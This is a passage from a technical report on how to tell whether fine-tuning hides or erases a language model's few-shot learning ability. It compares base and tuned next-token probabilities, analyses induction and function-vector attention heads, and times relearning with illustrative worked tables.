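Kossen and colleagues showed that models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt. They asked models to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the researchers, which could not have been in the pretraining data. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. Falcon-7B-Instruct was the only model that failed, although its base version succeeded. This suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to learn new tasks from examples, not just its access to familiar ones.

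The investigator can separate the two explanations by giving the same prompts to a never-trained control. If the control also needs about 200 demonstrations, the recovery is not evidence that the fine-tuned model kept any of the ability. If the control needs 200 and the fine-tuned model needs 20, the fine-tuned model has kept some of it. Where no such control exists, the investigator can test the fine-tuned model on a new rule of similar difficulty to estimate roughly how quickly it learns from scratch.

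Test reviews that share no opinion words with the demonstrations can also help show whether the original ability remains. A few dozen film reviews can teach a model that "dull" and "wooden" go with one label, but they can't teach it every word of praise or complaint. If the model labels the test reviews correctly, it is probably using a sentiment function that survived the fine-tuning. Running the base model on the same reviews shows what accuracy to expect from an intact function.

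If adding examples does not restore few-shot ability, that is weak evidence that the ability was erased. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, for example, context containing the suppressed patterns did not restore them, although the models could still interpret those patterns.

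## Compare the next-word probabilities of the two models

Next-token probabilities show how close the right label came to being the model's answer, which accuracy does not. Researchers have mostly compared these probabilities before and after fine-tuning to measure how much the training changed a model overall. The method needs some changes before it can be used to study few-shot ability.

### Rank every token of the answer

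The fine-tuned model first answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. The investigator then gives the base model the same prompt followed by the answer. At each position in the answer, the base model gives a probability to every next token, based only on the text before that position. The investigator sorts the tokens by probability and records the rank of the one the fine-tuned model chose. One pass through the base model produces all the ranks.

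A position is unshifted if the base model ranks the fine-tuned model's chosen token first, slightly shifted if it ranks that token second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Emma*, and the fine-tuned model replies "Great question! Jane Austen wrote it." If the base model ranks "Great" 40th and "Jane" first at their respective positions, the first position is shifted and the second is unshifted.

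| Token | Rank in the base model | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 57 | shifted |
| question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | 1 | unshifted |
| Jane | 2 | slightly shifted |
| Austen | 1 | unshifted |
| wrote | 1 | unshifted |
| it | 3 | slightly shifted |
| . | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight positions are unshifted, two are slightly shifted and one is shifted.

Ranks are a coarse measure. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the whole probability distribution at a position:

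KL = Σ P_tuned(w) · ln(P_tuned(w) / P_base(w)).

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge.

Token rank and KL divergence can give different results. Suppose the fine-tuned model splits its probability 0.99 to 0.01 between two tokens, and the base model splits it 0.51 to 0.49. The same token ranks first in both, so the position is unshifted, although the KL divergence is 0.62. Now suppose the fine-tuned model gives one token 0.28 and three others 0.24 each, and the base model gives the first 0.22 and the others 0.26 each. The fine-tuned model's top token ranks fourth in the base model, so the position is shifted, but the KL divergence is only 0.01.

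### How much fine-tuning shifts the probabilities

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They used 1,000 instructions, 200 of which tested how models handle harmful requests. On average, 77.7% of the tokens written by Llama-2-7b-chat ranked first in the base model and 92.2% ranked in the top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, meaning they ranked below third. They also compared Llama-2-7b with Vicuna-7b, and Mistral-7b with its instruction-tuned version. They reported a shifted share of 5 to 7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their averages for the first pair.

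The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic or safety-related words, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". The facts in an answer tended to fall at unshifted positions. The shift was largest at the start of the answer. After about five tokens, the chosen token's average rank in the base model was below 5, and by the end the base model gave the chosen tokens a probability close to 1.

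Lin and colleagues inferred that this kind of tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining. They also tested this by giving base models a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with the new prompt, while its chat version averaged 4.47. Mistral-7b scored 4.63 with the new prompt, higher than its instruction-tuned version at 4.44. This is good evidence that the base models could already do most of what the tuned models did on these instructions.

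Those models date from 2023, and later researchers have applied the comparison to other kinds of training. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (*ADEPT*, 2025) continued the pretraining of four base models on medical or mathematical text. Their method trains only copies of the layers that matter least to general ability, and they compared it with updating all the weights. They measured the shifts on MMLU questions, which cover many subjects. With their method, the tokens that shifted were largely subject terms, such as "diagnosis" and "theorem". With all the weights updated, the shifted tokens had no clear theme and included a marker that closes a chat turn.

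*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce worked solutions. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the correct ones more probable. The shifted words after supervised fine-tuning included many from the instructions and problem descriptions, such as "requested" and "allowed", while those after GRPO were more often about calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

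| Training | Text compared | Unshifted | Slightly shifted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b tuned into a chat model | Answers to instructions | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical text, all weights | MMLU | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Medical text, copied layers only | MMLU | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Mathematical text, all weights | MMLU | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Mathematical text, copied layers only | MMLU | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
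| Reasoning problems, supervised | Reasoning and mathematics | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning problems, GRPO | Reasoning and mathematics | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The small shift after GRPO is unsurprising, because the method reinforces answers that the model already writes. In this set-up, GRPO also ran for 190 steps, while supervised fine-tuning ran for about 1,500 steps at five times the learning rate, so we can't attribute the gap between the two rows to the training method alone.

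### Why a small shift can matter

In the medical experiments, a smaller shift came with a smaller loss of accuracy. Updating all the weights lowered MMLU accuracy by between 2.9 and 6.2 points in the four models, while training only the copied layers changed it by less than 0.3 points. In the reasoning experiments, however, GRPO shifted fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning but had a larger effect. On the researchers' own benchmark, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.2% to 52.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 44.5%. GRPO also raised accuracy more on this benchmark in the other two models.

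A few tokens can determine how a model approaches a task. In *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model wrote an answer and stopped wherever the probability of its top token fell below a threshold. A much smaller instruction-tuned model then supplied the next word, and the base model continued. The supplied words were often short openings such as "So, let's", which led the base model to work through a problem step by step.

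This procedure changed only about 10% of the tokens. Without demonstrations, it raised the average score of Gemma-2-27b on 11 benchmarks from 12.4 to 70.3, close to the 74.4 of the instruction-tuned version. The small model scored 55.7 by itself, so some of the gain may have come from its own knowledge. That explanation is less likely for the task of joining the last letters of several words, where the large base model got 6.7% right, the small tuned model 4.7%, and the two together 86.0%.

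Changes in the probabilities of a few tokens could hide an ability in a fine-tuned model, since a few words in a prompt can bring one out in a base model. When Wang and colleagues' mT5 answered a trivia question with "True", that one token was enough to replace the trivia task with a different one.

Fei and colleagues also found that base and tuned models mostly disagree where the base model gives no token a high probability. On school mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70b gave its most probable token a probability below 0.1, the chat version preferred a different token more than 90% of the time. A slight change in the probabilities may therefore be enough to produce many of these disagreements.

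The comparison makes the shift look smaller than it is, because the base model predicts each word from the text the fine-tuned model has written so far. Once the reply to the question about *Emma* starts with "Great", the base model is likely to predict "question", even though it would rarely have started with "Great" itself.

Suppose the base model gives the first token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.0001 and each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. Nine of the ten positions are unshifted, but the base model's probability of writing the whole answer is 0.0001 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 26,000.

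The shift may also decline along the answer because the opening words steer the base model. Lin and colleagues note that the untuned Llama-2 can answer a question fluently if its reply starts with "Thank you for asking! The". The base model evidently had the knowledge, but the opening words determined whether it used it. We would expect the KL divergence to fall if tuning changed only the opening. We would also expect it to fall if tuning changed how the model treats the whole request, and the opening then led the base model to respond in the same way.

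A tuned model can also give a wrong answer without any shifted positions. Lin and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, and the model said it had not. The base model, prompted with three sample answers, correctly named Meta. They don't report token ranks for this example, but if the base model ranks "Yes" first and "No" second, the tuned model's "No" is only slightly shifted, and the rest of the sentence follows naturally. In a classification task with two labels, a model could get every answer wrong and still have no shifted positions, because the wrong label would usually rank second.

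The comparison is also poorly suited to this report's question because it starts from the tuned model's answers. Lin and colleagues used it to find out where the abilities in those answers came from. If nearly all of the tuned model's tokens rank high in the base model, most of those abilities were probably there before tuning. An investigator of few-shot ability wants to know whether the base model's abilities survived tuning, and answers to ordinary instructions may not use them. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which supervised tuning on one instruction dataset cut Llama-13B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 36.9 to 2.8. A low share of shifted tokens on everyday requests would not rule out a loss of that size on other tasks.

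### Measure the label instead of the whole answer

To test few-shot ability, one could compare the two models' next-word probabilities only at the point in a few-shot prompt where the label belongs. This is a proposal, since the studies above measured shifts in replies to instructions, in reasoning problems and in exam questions. Both models read the same prompt and neither has written anything yet, so the fine-tuned model's output can't affect the base model's predictions.

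The investigator can reuse the prompts from the matched-minus-swapped test, in plain text and with arbitrary labels, and record two numbers from each model for each prompt. The first is the total probability of the task's labels, which measures how strongly the model expects this kind of answer. The second is 1 if the correct label has a higher probability than the other labels and 0 otherwise, however small these probabilities are. He and Hu's accuracies on Llama-2-7B are averages of the second number.

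The KL divergence over all tokens would miss the difference that matters here, which is whether a model still gives the correct label more probability than the wrong one. Suppose the base model gives the correct label 0.9, the wrong label 0.0999 and "True" 0.0001. Two fine-tuned models both give "True" 0.97, but one gives the correct label 0.02 and the wrong label 0.01, while the other gives the correct label 0.01 and the wrong label 0.02.

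| Measure | Correct label ahead | Wrong label ahead |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, all tokens | 8.81 | 8.83 |
| KL divergence, labels only | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The first row is nearly the same for both models because the increase in the probability of "True" accounts for almost all of it. For the second row, the investigator rescales each model's label probabilities to sum to one, then computes the divergence between them. The order of the labels now makes a clear difference. The investigator needs to average over several hundred prompts, because an intact model also gets some labels wrong.

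The investigator then repeats the measurement with more demonstrations. In this invented example, two fine-tuned models assign the same total probability to the labels at every step, and "True" is the most probable token until somewhere between 16 and 64 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Total probability of the labels, both models | Correct label ahead, model A | Correct label ahead, model B |
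|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.004 | 78% | 51% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 90% | 49% |
| 64 | 0.85 | 92% | 51% |

With 16 demonstrations, both models answer "True" every time, so their accuracy is zero. Model A, however, gives the correct label a higher probability than the other label in 90% of the prompts. It can distinguish the classes and has learned the label assignment from the demonstrations, but it gives both labels too little probability to output either one. A shifted task prior would produce this pattern. Model B has learned which words are the labels but not which label goes with which input. This could be because fine-tuning overwrote the task function or damaged the model's ability to learn from the demonstrations.

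In model A, the ranking of the labels by probability improves long before the answer changes. An accuracy test alone might need dozens of demonstrations to reveal the ability, and by then a never-trained control might also have learned the task from the prompt. That is less likely after four or 16 demonstrations, when the ranking can already reveal the ability, though the investigator should still run the control.

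Several precautions apply:

- The investigator needs the probabilities of the labels even when they are very small. Many interfaces return only the few most probable tokens, and a suppressed label may not be among them.
- Each label should be the correct answer in half of the prompts. Otherwise a model that simply finds one of the words more common could appear to know the answer.
- If the investigator swaps the labels in the demonstrations, the order should reverse.
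- If the fine-tuned model tends to start with a fixed phrase, both models' prompts should end with it, so that the label comes next.

With 200 prompts, a model that guesses will give the correct label the higher probability on about 43% to 57% of them, so a result such as 55% is no evidence that the ability survived.

Tasks with longer answers, such as translation, need a different comparison. The base model can write a translation, and the fine-tuned model can then rank each of its tokens, which reverses the roles in Lin and colleagues' method. If the fine-tuned model ranks the first German word very low but the later ones first, its habit of answering "True" may be hiding an ability to translate. However, a model that knows German but can't translate would also predict many of the later words, because it sees the earlier words of the base model's translation. The investigator can check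 for this by replacing the English sentence with an unrelated one. If the ranks barely change, the model is continuing the German text without translating.

If the fine-tuned model reliably gives the correct label a higher probability than the other labels, and the never-trained control doesn't, the fine-tuned model has kept some of the ability, even if it answers with something else. This result doesn't show how easily the ability could return to the model's answers. If the correct label ranks higher only as often as chance would predict, that is weaker evidence that the ability is gone. It counts as evidence only if the base model ranks the correct label higher on the same prompts, since otherwise there was no ability to lose. Even then, the fine-tuned model may still compute the correct label in its middle layers and lose it before the output, which could be detected only from its internal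 activations.

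## Look for the internal mechanisms of few-shot learning

An investigator who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can examine the attention heads that few-shot learning relies on. Researchers have identified induction heads, which predict whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the demonstrations pose. The investigator finds these heads in the base model, scores the same heads in the fine-tuned model, and disables them in both to see how much each model depends on them.

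### How to find induction heads

Suppose a prompt contains "lamp river seven" and later "lamp" again. At the second "lamp", an induction head puts most of its attention on "river" and makes "river" more probable as the next token. This works because a head in an earlier layer passes each token information about the one before it, so the position of "river" contains information about "lamp". The induction head then attends to positions that contain this information.

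Researchers test for this behaviour with random tokens, because a model can't guess the next random token from the meaning of the text. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used a sequence of 1,000 common tokens followed by the same sequence again. For a sequence of length N, the induction score of a head is

I = Σ a(i, i − N + 1) / (N − 1),

where a(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when the model processes token i. The sum runs over the second copy except for its last token. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the sixth token is the second A. Its term is a(6, 2), the attention to B, which followed the first A. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1.

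This score measures only where a head attends. The head also has to copy the token it finds, which depends on its value and output matrices. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured copying separately and found that heads with a positive attention score were more likely to have a positive copying score. A head can still have one without the other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of a model back to the training examples that produced them, was worse at finding the examples behind induction heads when it used only the attention pattern.

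### How to find function-vector heads

To find the heads that contribute to a function vector, researchers measure what happens when they replace one head's output.

Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. The investigator writes 100 prompts, each with ten correct pairs such as "hot, cold" and a new word at the end, and averages the head's output at the last token. The investigator then shuffles the answers in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might go with "tall", and the model gives the correct opposite of the new word a probability of only 0.10. Putting the head's average output from the correct prompts into this run raises the probability to 0.16. The function-vector score is the difference,

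P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt),

which here is 0.06. The numbers are invented. The investigator averages the score over many tasks, takes the heads with the highest scores and adds up their average outputs for one task to get that task's function vector.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models prompts with shuffled answers and added such vectors to their activations a third of the way through the layers. In most of the models, this recovered most of the accuracy they had with correct demonstrations. The vectors therefore carry much of what a model learns about the task from its demonstrations.

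### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

For several years, researchers usually attributed in-context learning to induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) supported this explanation with experiments in which disabling a small share of the highest-scoring induction heads reduced the benefit of demonstrations, by up to about 32% on abstract patterns.

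Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than disabling the top induction heads, especially in the larger models. They tested models with 70 million to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks, using ten demonstrations. They disabled heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts, so that the output no longer depends on the current prompt.

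Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but their scores are correlated. In seven of the 12 models, none of the top 2% of heads by one score was in the top 2% by the other, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so disabling induction heads can also disable some heads that encode the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

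They also explain why earlier work reached a different conclusion. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most of the models, induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do, but the measure doesn't track accuracy on few-shot tasks.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied three models built to a three-billion-parameter design: an ordinary transformer, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that applied a block of layers twice. In all three, disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did, while disabling induction heads did more to reduce how much the model's predictions improved between the 50th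 and 500th tokens of a text.

Induction heads are still essential for some kinds of learning from a prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models sequences built from repeated patterns of random tokens. With their induction heads disabled, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A test of how fine-tuning affects few-shot learning should therefore include both induction heads and function-vector heads, though function-vector heads are likely to matter more for tasks like sentiment classification.

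### A high score does not show that a head matters

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether stronger induction scores bring better few-shot learning. They pretrained some small models on natural text alone and others, using the same amount of computation, on natural text mixed with short copying exercises in which 20 random tokens appear twice in a row. The exercises barely changed few-shot accuracy, though they made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier at the two smaller model sizes.

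Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change on 19 simple tasks with ten demonstrations.

| Model size | Training text | Induction heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | With copying exercises | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
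| 0.5 billion | With copying exercises | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With copying exercises | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained with copying exercises depended less on their top induction heads at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced several heads that could substitute for one another. They conclude that a visible mechanism isn't necessarily one that the model depends on.

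The evidence is clearest at the smaller sizes. At one billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had both the earliest strong induction heads and the best scores on the simple tasks, so induction scores and few-shot ability went together at that size. The smallest model gained 17% when random heads were disabled, which shows how noisy its results are. None of the models was fine-tuned, but anyone comparing induction scores before and after fine-tuning faces the same problem.

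Kapl and colleagues' looped model ended training with about the same induction score as the ordinary one, but disabling larger shares of the induction heads harmed its few-shot performance more than the ordinary model's. Models with similar induction scores can therefore differ in how much they rely on these heads.

A head can also keep its characteristic attention pattern after losing a more useful ability. In some of Saanum and colleagues' sequences, a token had different successors in different contexts, and certain induction heads learned which successor to attend to. When the researchers disabled a head in the layer before one of these in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the one from the right context. A test on random tokens that appear twice would probably miss this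 damage, because each token has only one successor. He and Hu's attention score was misleading for a similar reason when it rose almost to its maximum on one task without any learning.

### Score and disable the heads in both models

The investigator starts with tasks on which the base model clearly learns from demonstrations and divides them into two sets, one to find the heads and the other to measure accuracy. With a single set, the investigator would choose heads partly because they happened to help on the test tasks. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score heads and 19 others to measure accuracy.

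Next, the investigator computes both scores for every head in the base model and keeps the top 2% for each score. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so this gives about 20 per score. They then score the same heads in the fine-tuned model.

The function-vector score needs a correction here because it depends on how much probability the model gives to the task's answers. Suppose that after entailment training, the model gives "True" 99% of the probability and divides the remaining 1% among the other tokens in the same proportions as before. In the example above, replacing the head's output now raises the correct answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0016. The score has fallen from 0.06 to 0.0006, although the head does what it did before. The investigator can avoid this by comparing the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.6 in both models, or by rescaling the probabilities of the task's labels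 to sum to one.

Function-vector scores may also be too small to compare. Yin and Steinhardt found unusually low scores in Llama-2-7B, so a change after fine-tuning would be hard to tell from noise in that model. The investigator can instead measure the combined effect of the top attention heads.

The investigator then disables the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with their averages in that model, and repeats the matched-minus-swapped test. Disabling the same number of random heads shows how much harm comes from disabling heads in general. The gaps below are invented.

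| Model | All heads working | Function-vector heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Model A still learns from demonstrations through the same heads as the base model, though less well. Model B seems to use other heads, so the investigator should search all its heads again.

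Model C is the case an investigator most wants to understand, but disabling its heads reveals nothing because it has almost no gap left to lose. One option is to measure whether the model gives the correct label a higher probability than the wrong one, which can reveal an ability that doesn't appear in its answers. Another is to disable the original heads on a translated or longer prompt that brought back the model's few-shot ability. If the gap on that prompt disappears, the recovered ability depends on the same heads as in the base model. If nothing brings the ability back, disabling heads can't show whether the mechanism is hidden or missing.

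### Direct comparisons of base and fine-tuned models

Few researchers have compared these heads in a base model and its fine-tuned version. Bajaj and colleagues did so for the induction heads of four model families.

| Model | Average induction score, base | Average induction score, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.26 |
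| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The largest change is 0.04, and the scores' standard deviations range from 0.05 to 0.14. These averages suggest that instruction tuning left induction heads largely intact. But Yin and Steinhardt found that most heads score low, so these averages over heads are surprisingly high, and the comparison needs replication.

Instruction tuning changed Mistral's behaviour much more than its score. Bajaj and colleagues gave each model 500 random words followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list. The base version of Mistral gave the highest probability to the repeated word itself, while the instruction-tuned version favoured the word that had followed it in the list. The tuned version therefore behaved more like an induction head, even though its average score was slightly lower.

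Disabling the 100 heads with the highest induction scores substantially lowered the probability of the following word in every version that had clearly favoured it. In the tuned Mistral, it fell from 0.043 with one head disabled to 0.014 with 100. Bajaj and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen on ten demonstrations of repeating a list in order, and disabling induction heads harmed performance more than disabling random heads. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn this task, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

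*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared heads that represent tasks, which it calls lexical task heads, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base models had fewer of these heads for most tasks, but the heads were largely the same in both versions and had comparable effects on the output. This suggests that instruction tuning adds to existing task mechanisms rather than replacing them.

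However, instructions and demonstrations seem to work through partly different heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) computed one function vector from demonstrations of a task and another from instructions for it. Only a few of the top heads contributed to both. The top heads for instructions tended to lie in earlier layers in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models. So the heads that respond to demonstrations may still be damaged even if an instruction restores the right answer after fine-tuning.

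The layers that fine-tuning changes most are generally not the ones that matter most for the task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen et al., 2026) found this by comparing attention in four models before and after training on sentiment classification, question answering or translation. The size of a change in attention therefore doesn't show which mechanisms fine-tuning damaged and which survived. The paper also cites Prakash et al. (2024), where fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing mechanism for keeping track of entities.

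None of these comparisons both measured a loss of few-shot accuracy and traced it to function-vector heads in the same pair of models. The closest evidence comes from a study that started with chat models.

### The continual instruction-tuning study

Jiang and colleagues trained each model on five tasks in a row, with 1,000 examples per task. They then tested it on 190 questions from each of four other datasets: Hellaswag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), CommonsenseQA, Alpaca (following general instructions) and a set of object-counting problems. The table shows Llama-2-7B-chat's scores before and after training on a sequence of classification tasks. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, which equals accuracy for multiple-choice questions.

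| Test | No demonstrations, before | No demonstrations, after | Five demonstrations, before | Five demonstrations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellaswag | 57.9 | 47.4 | 59.0 | 24.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.4 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 27.9 |
| Alpaca | 26.5 | 32.0 | 35.2 | 28.9 |
| Object counting | 27.1 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| Average | 42.2 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 27.0 |

The average fell by 19.60 points with five demonstrations and by 4.48 without any. With demonstrations, the model did no better than chance on Hellaswag, which has four options per question. The five-shot average also fell more than the zero-shot average in nine combinations of model and training sequence beyond the 12 already described.

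The loss varied greatly between sequences. All five tasks in this sequence were sentiment analysis. The same model lost only one point with five demonstrations after a second classification sequence, which mixed sentiment with other tasks such as ethical judgement. A narrow sequence might shift the task prior further, but more varied sequences didn't always lead to smaller losses. The model lost 9.5 points after a sequence of only summarization tasks and 21.5 after a mixed sequence of generation tasks.

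Jiang and colleagues computed the function vector of each test task before and after training, from the outputs of ten attention heads. When performance on a task fell, its vector had usually moved further from the original, and when performance recovered, the vector tended to move back. For Hellaswag during the summarization sequence, the R² between performance and the shift in the vector was 0.873. They found no such relationship for object counting, where they saw no forgetting. The similarity of the models' final-layer activations and the distance between their weights were both worse predictors of performance.

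They then added the original model's function vector for the test task to the fine-tuned models' activations, which raised the Hellaswag score by 7.3 points on average in one setting. In another experiment, they subtracted the function vector of the task the model had just learned. For a model that had finished all five tasks, this raised the Hellaswag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that training on new tasks had "overshadowed" the old task functions and had not overwritten them.

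### Does the evidence support "overshadowed"?

The subtraction experiment is the better evidence because it gives the model no information about the test task. If removing the influence of the new task improves the answers, the model must still have been able to do at least part of the old one. But the recovery was incomplete. If the model was Llama-2-7B-chat, which originally scored about 58, the subtraction recovered about half the loss. The other half might be due to an imperfect intervention or to damage to the task function.

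For the addition experiment, Jiang and colleagues tried the vector at layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and reported the best result, which inflates the gain. If an intervention had no real effect but randomly switched 38 of the 190 answers between right and wrong, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the best of five independent attempts would show an average gain of about 3.8. The observed gain was 7.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Choosing the layer on separate questions would give a fairer estimate.

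The controls are also incomplete. Jiang and colleagues report that random vectors had a negligible effect, but they ran this comparison on the original model. A fine-tuned model that wrongly answers with sentiment labels might improve after any intervention that makes those labels less likely. A better control would be the vector of a different task with the same answer format. If the CommonsenseQA vector raised the Hellaswag score as much as Hellaswag's own vector did, the intervention might only be restoring the model's general tendency to answer multiple-choice questions.

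When Jiang and colleagues searched again during training on the summarization sequence, some of the ten heads with the largest effects had changed. They describe the shift as slow and slight, and kept computing function vectors from the original heads. This is reasonable if those heads still account for most of the effect, but part of the apparent change in a function vector could come from the task representation moving to other heads.

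The training method also limited what fine-tuning could overwrite. In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices of attention. The MLPs kept their original weights, so fine-tuning could not have overwritten any part of a task function stored there, though changes to attention could still alter the inputs to those layers. Training all the weights might do more lasting damage.

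The biggest limitation is that the experiment doesn't show whether a shifted prior or a weakened ability to read demonstrations caused the five-shot loss. A function vector taken from the original model already contains the result of reading demonstrations, so adding it shows only that the fine-tuned model can carry out the task once something else has identified it.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of few-shot ability. They added two penalties to the training, one for changing the outputs of the function-vector heads and another for moving the model's predictions away from those of the previous model with the function vector added. On a wider set of six tests, Llama-2-7B-chat originally averaged 54.43 with five demonstrations. After the sentiment sequence, it scored 27.71 with ordinary training and 53.24 with the penalties. The penalties also slightly improved its performance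 on the tasks it was trained on. This fits the idea that the loss happens through changes in these heads. But the second penalty constrains the model's predictions directly, so protecting the heads may not explain the whole benefit. Preventing the loss also doesn't show that the ability was only hidden in the model trained without the penalties.

### Exchange function vectors between the models

To extend the study, an investigator can compute a function vector in each model from that model's own few-shot prompts, then add each vector to both models as they process prompts without useful demonstrations. Each pairing of vector and model tests a different part of the few-shot learning process.

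| Source of the vector | Model that receives it | What a recovery shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model can still carry out the task |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model | The fine-tuned model still turns demonstrations into a usable task representation |
| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | Both abilities survive |

If the fine-tuned model fails on an ordinary few-shot prompt, but adding the vector from its own heads at greater strength restores the task, then the heads still produce the right representation and something else in the model outweighs it. This would be strong evidence of suppression, because the vector comes entirely from the fine-tuned model. Vectors from prompts with shuffled answers should not have the same effect. If they do, the heads may be responding to the inputs or the format rather than to how inputs are paired with answers.

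A failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have changed how later layers encode information. A vector from one model might then not work in the other even if both still have the ability. The investigator should first test the method within the base model, and use only tasks whose vector has a clear effect there. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights didn't recover most of its accuracy from a function vector even without fine-tuning.

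## Retrain briefly and time the return

An ability that no prompt or function vector restores may still be in the model. Retraining shows more directly how much of it the model has kept, because a suppressed ability should return much faster than an erased one. The investigator retrains copies to keep the original model unchanged.

### Measure the saving

The investigator retrains two models. One is the fine-tuned model, and the other is a never-trained control, which has the same size, the same general training and the same fine-tuning but never had the ability. Both get the same small retraining set, in the same order and with the same learning rate. Every few steps, the investigator tests both models on items and tasks outside the set and notes when each reaches a score fixed in advance. The relearning saving is

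saving = 1 − T_lost / T_never,

where T_lost is the number of steps the fine-tuned model needs and T_never is the number the control needs. A saving near 1 means that the model had almost nothing to relearn. A saving of 0 means that having once had the ability gives no advantage.

In this invented example, fine-tuning has cut a model's matched-minus-swapped gap from 0.60 to 0.10, and the investigator sets the target at 0.40.

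| Retraining steps | Gap on held-out tasks, fine-tuned model | Gap on held-out tasks, never-trained control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The fine-tuned model reaches the target after 30 steps and the control after 300, so the saving is 1 − 30/300, or 90%. Part of this saving comes from the fine-tuned model's higher starting score. The control needs 100 steps to reach 0.10, where the fine-tuned model began, and 200 more to reach the target. If both models are timed from 0.10, the saving is 1 − 30/200, or 85%.

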